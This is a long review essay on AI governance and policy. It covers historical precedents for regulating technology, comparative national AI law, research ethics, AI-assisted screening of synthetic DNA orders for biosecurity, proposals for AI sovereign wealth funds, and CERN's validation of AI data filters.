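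Blau and colleagues also asked the makers of AI models to publish details of their training data and archive old models so that other scientists could repeat studies. They proposed that the National Academies create a Strategic Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Science, which would regularly update this advice.

The editorial proposed no penalties and relied mainly on scientists and companies to behave well. One of the papers written for the same panel gave reasons to doubt that this would be enough.

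### Three precedents: bombs, genes and lie detectors

The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser wrote that paper. In the *Issues* version, *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, they looked at three earlier technologies and concluded that researchers had never managed to govern a powerful technology alone. Kaiser also signed the editorial.

The first precedent is nuclear weapons. In spring 1939, a few months after the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing their fission findings. They refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries, so Szilard suggested that journals register papers but hold back the sensitive ones. Some journals did. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that American papers on fission had become scarce, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow to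 act.

The US government took control in 1942 with the Manhattan Project, which limited what each worker could know. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act made categories of nuclear information secret by default and gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material. Scientists who had lobbied for civilian control became targets of the FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, and officials often cited national security to deny their lawyers relevant evidence. The Soviet Union still built its own bombs within a few years, with help from spies. Aidinoff and Kaiser accepted that some secrets needed protection but thought the system had blocked legitimate research, silenced critics and arguably sped up the arms race.

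Their more hopeful case is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In the mid-1970s Paul Berg and other biologists feared it might create dangerous microbes and called for a voluntary pause on some experiments. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, a group made up almost entirely of life scientists proposed safety rules. In June 1976 these became the basis of federal guidelines for research funded by the National Institutes of Health.

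On the evening the guidelines came out, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on the research. People often leave this part out when they praise the scientists for regulating themselves. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, questioned scientists and hosted debates on competing safety rules, while the city threatened a complete ban. The board called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal rules, and the city council passed an ordinance in February 1977. Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser thought public participation had built the necessary trust. Harvard and MIT might have attracted the industry anyway, but strict local rules at least did not drive it away.

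The polygraph, or lie detector, is their example of a technology that escaped control. In 1921 John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, tried his device on the residents of a boardinghouse where a diamond had disappeared. One woman's blood pressure dropped sharply, and she confessed after days of further questioning. Newspapers covered the machine enthusiastically. A judge rejected polygraph evidence in a murder case in 1922, which led to a rule that courts should admit only scientific methods with general acceptance among scientists. Polygraph use grew outside the courts. In 1983 a congressional research office found only limited evidence that the tests worked, and estimated that employers outside the federal government gave more than a million a year.

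Aidinoff and Kaiser saw facial recognition following the same pattern. In federal tests of nearly 200 algorithms, false matches were up to a hundred times more common for Black men from West Africa than for white men from Eastern Europe. Yet American police could buy such software without any regulation, and several Black men had been wrongly arrested.

Their account of the polygraph leaves out the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, in which Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants. The law came 67 years after Larson's first case. It weakens their claim that the polygraph spread without democratic control, but the long delay strengthens their argument for acting before a technology is common.

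They concluded from the three cases that self-policing is not enough, that oversight must include people outside research, and that reviews must be repeated as technology and its uses change. However, Jamieson and colleagues, introducing the same paper in their book, wrote that Asilomar had confirmed the importance of scientists' self-regulation.

### How well the analogies fit AI

Michael Vermeer of RAND, a policy research organization, made a similar comparison in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024). He asked how dangerous each technology was, how hard it was to develop and whether governments could control its physical parts.

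| Technology | What happened, in Vermeer's account | The kind of AI it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | States controlled materials and tests, and far fewer countries built bombs than experts had feared | Very dangerous AI that needs huge resources and hardware that inspectors can monitor |
| The internet | The US government paid for early research and then left standards to private groups | AI with minimal risks |
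| Encryption | Export controls slowed its spread, but determined users got it anyway and US companies probably lost sales | Dangerous AI that is easy to build, as a warning against heavy controls |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused, agreed on rules and resumed, but later split over editing human embryos | Dangerous AI that is easy to build, if experts can agree on the risks |

Vermeer judged nuclear governance more favorably than Aidinoff and Kaiser did. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built or acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Aidinoff and Kaiser were writing about secrecy, which failed, while most of the success Vermeer described came from controlling uranium, plutonium and missiles.

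The history of encryption supports the same conclusion. For about two decades the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Companies responded by deliberately weakening the versions they built for foreign customers, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to this practice in 2023. For AI, this suggests that controls on advanced chips and data centers are more likely to work than controls on software. Once somebody publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), others can copy them at almost no cost.

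The essays disagree about Asilomar. Vermeer called it a widely recognized success and credited a small community of researchers who agreed about a narrow set of technical risks. Aidinoff and Kaiser better explain how the public came to accept the research, because Cambridge and several other cities refused to simply adopt the scientists' rules. Vermeer also left biological weapons out of the comparison, which matters because agreement among scientists did not bind their governments. The Soviet Union, whose delegates joined the consensus at Asilomar, was then starting a secret program to engineer germs for war.

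Vermeer doubted that a pause on AI would work without agreement about the danger, and noted that even many signatories of the 2023 letter had ignored it. None of the precedents involves a technology that could act on its own, so they are a better guide to who should make the rules than to how to control the systems.

### Gasser's map of national rules

Urs Gasser, a law and policy scholar in Munich, compared what governments were doing about AI in 2024. In *Governing AI With Intelligence*, he placed countries on two scales. One runs from soft law, such as voluntary standards and ethical guidelines, to hard law, which is binding and carries penalties. The other runs from sectoral rules, which differ between fields such as health care and transportation, to horizontal rules, which cover most uses of AI.

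The European Union was close to the corner for hard and horizontal law. Its AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and places strict duties on others, such as those in education or policing. The United States was harder to place. According to *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, the full version of Gasser's paper, it had traditionally regulated by sector and relied heavily on soft law, including voluntary promises by AI companies. But some states and cities had binding rules, and President Biden's 2023 executive order moved the country toward the horizontal end by giving instructions to the whole federal government.

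The number of bills is a weak indication of where a country belongs. A chart that *Issues* printed with the essay counts 285 in the United States and 35 at EU level, including many that never became law. Gasser also warned that strict rules may go unenforced, and cited a study that found this in China.

The EU has kept its approach to regulating AI since then but has slowed down. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans began to apply in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models followed that August. The European Commission dropped a planned law on liability for AI, and in November 2025 it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

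President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and later directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. States kept legislating, and California now requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. By late 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, but the executive branch was influencing when companies could release their most advanced models. This pressure fits poorly on Gasser's map because it can be as strong as hard law without the clear rules of a statute.

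Gasser advised making rules easy to revise, since lawmakers "often fly in the dark" about what will work. He also wanted countries to make parts of their systems, such as risk assessment methods, compatible and to train the people who must apply the rules.

Three writers replied in the Fall 2024 Forum, under the title *Second-Order Effects of Artificial Intelligence*. A computer scientist at Southern Methodist University praised the essay and asked policymakers to consider indirect effects too, such as lost jobs and AI's electricity use. A Harvard professor, evidently Martha Minow, who had served on the panel with Gasser, wanted workers' groups, Indigenous groups, religious organizations and others to help design AI as well as govern it.

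The third writer, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, was more critical. Gasser saw patterns in the variety of national rules, but this writer thought the variety was equally evidence that countries had failed to agree. Gasser had admitted in the essay that no universal formula was coming, so the two disagreed less than the letter suggests. The writer was right, though, that similar aims do not settle how much risk people should accept for which benefits. The writer also named dependency on AI as a danger and asked governments to value human reasoning more.

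### Research subjects, justice and communities

The remaining essays were about the people AI affects. Mary Gray, who had a letter on workers' skills in the Forum in 2018, began *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust* with a 2014 experiment in which researchers at Facebook and Cornell changed the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people without asking them, to see whether emotions spread online. Gray argued that much AI research treats people the same way, and that removing names from data does not protect them. When AOL released 20 million anonymized searches in 2006, reporters identified one of the users within days.

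Gray wanted AI researchers to follow the Belmont principles, which American medical research has used since the 1970s and require consent, benefits that outweigh the harms, and fair treatment. She thought researchers also owed something to the groups their models describe, including people who had contributed no data. Her example of good practice was ASL Citizen, a collection of about 84,000 videos of American Sign Language. The signers gave consent and could withdraw their videos at any time, and deaf people stood to benefit from the results. These conditions are much harder to meet for a model trained on billions of web pages. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, from the first collection, Linnet Taylor called generative AI an experiment on society and wanted regulators to take responsibility for it instead of leaving individuals to protect themselves.

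In *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation*, the philosopher Alex John London wanted to judge new technology by whether it helps people live freely and as equals. Jamieson and colleagues explained that this approach covers effects on whole institutions and the many people who shape innovation indirectly, which a study of one product and its users could miss.

Parthasarathy and Katzman (2024), in *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All*, argued that regulation can stop some harmful AI but gives developers no reason to build what disadvantaged people need. They wanted marginalized communities to help choose the problems AI should address. As a warning, they cited a project that gave children computers that broke often, needed unreliable electricity and did little for local educational goals. They admitted that working with communities may be slower and harder to scale. Karine Gentelet,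 in the first collection, wanted citizens to have a way to report harm after deployment as well, including better access to the courts. She told her audiences that people do not need technical expertise to recognize that AI could harm them, just as they do not need to be mechanics to know that being hit by a car would be bad.

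## Essays on AI in security, science, medicine, education and the economy

The 2024 collections were mostly about who should govern AI, while the Fall 2026 issue takes up particular areas of policy. According to Exact Editions' descriptions, three of its pieces are about biological attacks, the profits from AI and trust in scientific research. All three treat AI as something governments can use or profit from, as well as something they must control.

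### Looking for people who plan biological attacks

Edward You (2026), in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI*, argued that people should pay at least as much attention to how AI can improve biosecurity as to the threats it poses. You is a biochemist who worked for the FBI for over 20 years, mostly in its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate. He began with the trade in synthetic DNA. Laboratories order genetic sequences from manufacturers, and somebody could order the genes for a toxin or a dangerous virus.

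In 2008 he moved to FBI headquarters, where he helped the Department of Health and Human Services prepare its 2010 guidance for DNA companies. The voluntary guidance asked companies to screen both the order and the customer, which is still the basic approach. The drafters had to work out what people were ordering and what they intended to do with it. They knew a lot about biology, so they drew up lists of sequences of concern, but they did much less about intent, which requires understanding how people behave. Looking back, he would have invited people who understand logistics and the relationships between customers and vendors.

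He hopes AI can now help with intent by uncovering suspicious activity and possible bad actors before they become a threat. A list of sequences can't do that, because a vaccine laboratory may have ordered a dangerous sequence, and a harmless-looking one may be part of an order that somebody has split between several companies. Software with access to a customer's purchases from many vendors might detect that they don't fit the customer's stated work.

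The anthrax letters of 2001 show why it isn't enough to check who the customer is. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an Army scientist with a Top Secret clearance who worked under the federal program that regulates dangerous pathogens. He would have passed almost any check of whether a customer was legitimate. Unusual behavior would have been the most likely warning sign from such a person.

The main objection to searching for suspicious behavior is that bioterrorists are extremely rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of a million customers are planning an attack, and that an AI system flags 90% of them and only 1% of everyone else. It would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 other customers, so more than 99.9% of the people it flagged would be innocent. Real attackers are probably rarer, which would make the problem worse. The system would also have very few past cases to learn from.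 Its results might help a company decide which customers to phone, but they would be a poor reason for the FBI to open an investigation.

Somebody would also have to hold the purchase records. DNA companies compete and have reasons to keep their customer lists private, and many scientists would not want the FBI to hold the records.

His career suggests that he would want scientists to take a large part in any such system. In *Edward You Protected America From Bioterror*, a podcast episode released before the essay, he told Margonelli that governments can't copy for biology the controls on nuclear and chemical weapons, which need specific materials and expertise that officials can monitor fairly easily. Biological materials occur in nature and the methods are open to anyone, so similar controls would probably hinder innovation. He preferred to turn students, company executives and amateur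 biologists into "guardians of science" who look out for misuse in their own field.

In 2009 he organized the FBI's first conference on synthetic biology, in San Francisco. It introduced academics, companies and do-it-yourself biologists to the local agents they should call if they saw something suspicious. The do-it-yourself biologists later wrote an American and an international code of ethics. On another occasion, students warned him that people could engineer baker's yeast to produce ingredients for medicines, and that a drug cartel might use the technique to make opioids. This was years before the technique was commercially viable, and officials who were worried about viruses and toxins had not considered narcotics.

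The yeast story is good evidence that scientists can spot dangers early. It is weaker evidence that they would catch an attacker, and he gave no example of a tip that had stopped one. Still, a colleague who knows what a laboratory is working on can dismiss a false alarm much faster than software can.

### How DNA screening is changing

The voluntary system he helped design is gradually becoming compulsory. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traced its path from industry practice to government action under successive administrations. Both parties see screening as a matter of national security, and the industry supports putting it into law. But a new federal policy covers only government-funded science. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works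 on biological threats, called on Congress to extend the rules to all buyers, using text that already exists.

Hopkins warned that Congress might stay gridlocked and that companies might shape the rules to suit themselves. One recommended remedy was federal purchasing, which Doty and Sarkesian had proposed for AI in *Issues* in 2021. Foreign companies might also start screening so they could keep selling to American customers, which would spread the practice without a treaty.

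In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommended using AI to screen orders for genetic sequences instead of the customers who place them. CSIS expects today's lists of dangerous sequences to miss more and more AI-generated agents, because a new sequence can do the same damage as a known one without closely resembling it. An AI system could instead estimate what a sequence does and sort orders into tiers of risk. This would require far less surveillance of scientists than searching for suspicious behavior, but it could not distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who orders the same gene, so a good system would need to check both the order and the customer.

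*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate buyers to face little extra cost or trouble. Meeting these goals could still leave some companies that don't screen and some that miss dangerous sequences.

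Up to a fifth of companies could still skip some of the screening, and an attacker needs only one. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through. Essays in *Issues* usually argue for more openness about how oversight works, and Aidinoff and Kaiser described how nuclear secrecy silenced critics. Some secrecy seems justified here, as long as independent testers can see which companies fail.

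The magazine's editors make a similar point in introducing their series *Navigating a Polluted Information Ecosystem*, where they say that a focus on fact-checking reveals little about how people create and share information.

### Medicine, education and dependence on China

On the Issues in Science and Technology podcast, he complained that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were mostly worried about whether somebody could use AI to design a catastrophic pathogen. His own "nightmare scenario" was that the United States would come to depend on China for its medicines.

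His argument starts with the point that gene editing becomes more accurate as scientists collect more genomes, and that developers of new treatments can learn from health records. In 2014 he held a workshop with the American Association for the Advancement of Science and a United Nations crime research institute, where experts from companies such as Google, Intel and Amazon discussed the security of biological data. They agreed that people were doing a lot to protect privacy but very little about the risks to the economy and national security. He said China has since invested in collecting data, in AI to analyze it and in factories to make the resulting treatments.

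His main example was CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells from a cancer patient, modify them to attack the cancer and put them back. He said China sponsors more clinical trials of it than any other country. He feared China would therefore shape the standards for trials and products, and eventually control much of what American health care needs. Americans struggled to get masks during the pandemic because they had moved production to China, which took over the factories.

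Margonelli pointed out that an earlier generation would have welcomed a cure for diabetes from China or Belgium. He agreed that a cure would be good news at first but said the danger came later, with dependence. This is convincing for masks and drug ingredients, which a government can hold back in a crisis, but less so for discoveries, which other countries can learn from. He also exaggerated when he said that almost all of America's generic drugs come from China. India supplies more, though its manufacturers buy many of their ingredients from China. More factories and stockpiles would reduce this dependence even if China led in biotechnology.

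He was too quick to play down engineered pathogens. Dependence on foreign medicine builds up over years and gives governments time to react, which a pandemic might not.

He described the competition with China as a space race rather than an arms race because he thought export controls were necessary but would not be enough to win. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded the training of scientists and engineers. He wanted a similar investment in biotechnology, along with a coalition of partner countries. A space race differs less from an arms race than he suggested, since it also has a loser and gives each side a reason to hurry.

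His most specific proposal for education was a single class in middle-school biology. It would cover the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and two cases of abuse in biology. In the Tuskegee study, government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In the other case, the cells of Henrietta Lacks, a cancer patient, became a valuable research tool without her consent. He wanted to reach everyone because AI lets computer scientists do powerful things in biology without ever having discussed biosecurity. But one class at age 13 would be easy to forget. Universities could teach the same material to computer science students when they begin to work with biological data, and he did encourage students in biology and computer science to spend more time together.

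### A public fund for AI wealth

In the issue's piece on economic policy, Canadian scholars and legislators propose an AI sovereign wealth fund. They expect AI to produce spectacular wealth for relatively few companies and people, and they want to use the fund to share the profits more equitably.

The Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026) explained that a sovereign wealth fund normally invests a country's existing wealth, such as oil revenue, in a range of mostly foreign assets. Norway's fund helps pay for a generous welfare state. Alaska's much smaller fund pays each resident about $1,000 a year, according to the British magazine Prospect.

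An AI fund has no oil revenue, so its designers must find money or shares elsewhere. The best-known plan of 2026 is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, has summarized its terms. Vice President JD Vance supports a milder version, according to the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank.

Canada has several plans of its own. In April 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the Canada Strong Fund. Koplovich, Laurin and Busby (2026) noted in *The New Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the government plans to set it up with borrowed money. In a brief to a Senate committee that same month, Tong (2026) suggested a fund for AI. In *Canada's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Yang and Marinescu (2026) called the Canada Strong Fund a start but wanted something much larger.

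| Plan | What the fund would hold | Other main feature |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Half the stock of the leading AI companies, from a one-time compulsory transfer | The government would get votes and board seats |
| Vance | Stakes in AI companies that the government would buy | Few details so far |
| Canada Strong Fund | Canadian projects and companies | $25 billion of borrowing |
| Tong | Stakes in AI infrastructure operating in Canada | Governance modeled on Canada's national pension investor |
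| Yang and Marinescu | Natural, technological, financial and publicly created wealth | Dividends for all Canadians |

Fortune (2026) reported that about seven in ten Americans in a June 2026 survey supported the stock transfer Sanders wants. Canada could not easily copy this policy, because the leading AI companies are American, and Canadian law can't make them hand over half their stock. Canada could ask for a stake in data centers on its territory, perhaps in return for land or electricity, which is close to what Tong had in mind. But a data center may earn only a small part of the profit from the AI that runs in it.

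Otherwise Canada would have to buy shares, which would distribute much less wealth than a transfer. Share prices already include expected profits, so the fund would get a bargain only if AI did better than investors expected. If Canada borrowed $25 billion at 3.5% and earned 7%, it would make $875 million a year after interest, or about $21 for each of its roughly 41 million people. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need more than $1 trillion to pay everyone $1,000 a year.

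A better argument for buying shares is that they work as insurance. If AI replaces many workers, wages may fall while AI companies become more valuable, so the fund would grow just when people needed it. Tong argued that who owns the machines matters more than how to tax them afterward. This makes particular sense for Canada, since much of the profit may be booked where Canada can't tax it.

For this purpose the fund should own shares in many companies around the world, so the Canada Strong Fund, which invests at home, is a poor model. Borrowing also makes the insurance riskier. If AI disappoints, Canadians would still have to repay the debt, while Americans would lose little because they had received their stock for nothing.

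The fund would also need managers whom politicians can't easily direct. Tong's model, the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, invests workers' and employers' pension contributions at arm's length from ministers. Under the Sanders bill, the government would help run companies that it also regulates. Prospect doubted that Washington could handle both roles responsibly. That doubt is reasonable, because a government that needs AI shares to rise may hesitate to impose costly safety rules. Ma (2026), in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, thought a well-designed fund could keep ownership and regulation separate.

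The conflict would be milder in Canada, which would probably be a small shareholder in foreign companies, but Canada would also have little influence over them. Sanders wanted his fund to give the public oversight of dangerous AI as well as a share of the money, but a Canadian fund could realistically provide only the money.

Economists also disagree about whether governments should own such companies. The Manhattan Institute called both American plans a terrible idea, while Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie's AI Wealth Fund Idea Don't Hold Up* (2026) rejected the arguments against public ownership. The disagreement matters less for a Canadian fund that bought ordinary shares on the open market, since Canada's pension investor already does so.

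Supporters of these funds differ over how to spend the returns. Yang and Marinescu want dividends, whereas Ma wants governments to reinvest some of the money in national capabilities instead of paying it all out. Dividends would help laid-off workers sooner and give voters a reason to defend the fund. But neither approach could do much while a fund is still small.

### What regulators might learn from CERN

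In the third piece, a cultural anthropologist argued that CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, has many lessons for European regulators about building trust and transparency when scientists use AI.

Feresin (2026) explained in *At CERN, AI will drive future discoveries* that CERN's Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million particle collisions a second, far more than computers can handle. Filters select which collisions to keep in real time, increasingly with the help of AI. Trust is an unusually clear problem here because nobody can go back and examine the data a filter has discarded. If the filter is biased toward what physicists already expect, it might discard a collision that would have surprised them.

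Physicists have ways to guard against this. They keep some collisions at random, regardless of what the filters would choose, to check what the filters miss. Separate teams also run CERN's two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, and look for many of the same particles. Both teams found the Higgs boson in 2012. When a second team reaches the same result with a different detector, physicists can trust it without understanding every step of a filter.

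RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* describes a working group, under a European Commission initiative, that is still looking for common principles for AI in research. The group is asking how scientists can build explainability, accountability and robust validation into their work, and how to maintain public trust. CERN's random samples and rival teams are concrete ways to do the validation. If a laboratory uses AI to discard data, a regulator could ask it to keep a random sample of the discarded data, which would cost relatively little.

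The main objection is that CERN is an easy case. Governments pay for it, its scientists share a goal, and its data include no personal information. A hospital can't publish its patients' records in the same way, and a drug company has commercial reasons to hide how its AI chose a molecule. Few fields could afford a second team with its own machine. Regulators could still require companies to let outside scientists test an AI system on data its makers have not seen, though many companies, unlike CERN's physicists, would not do so voluntarily.
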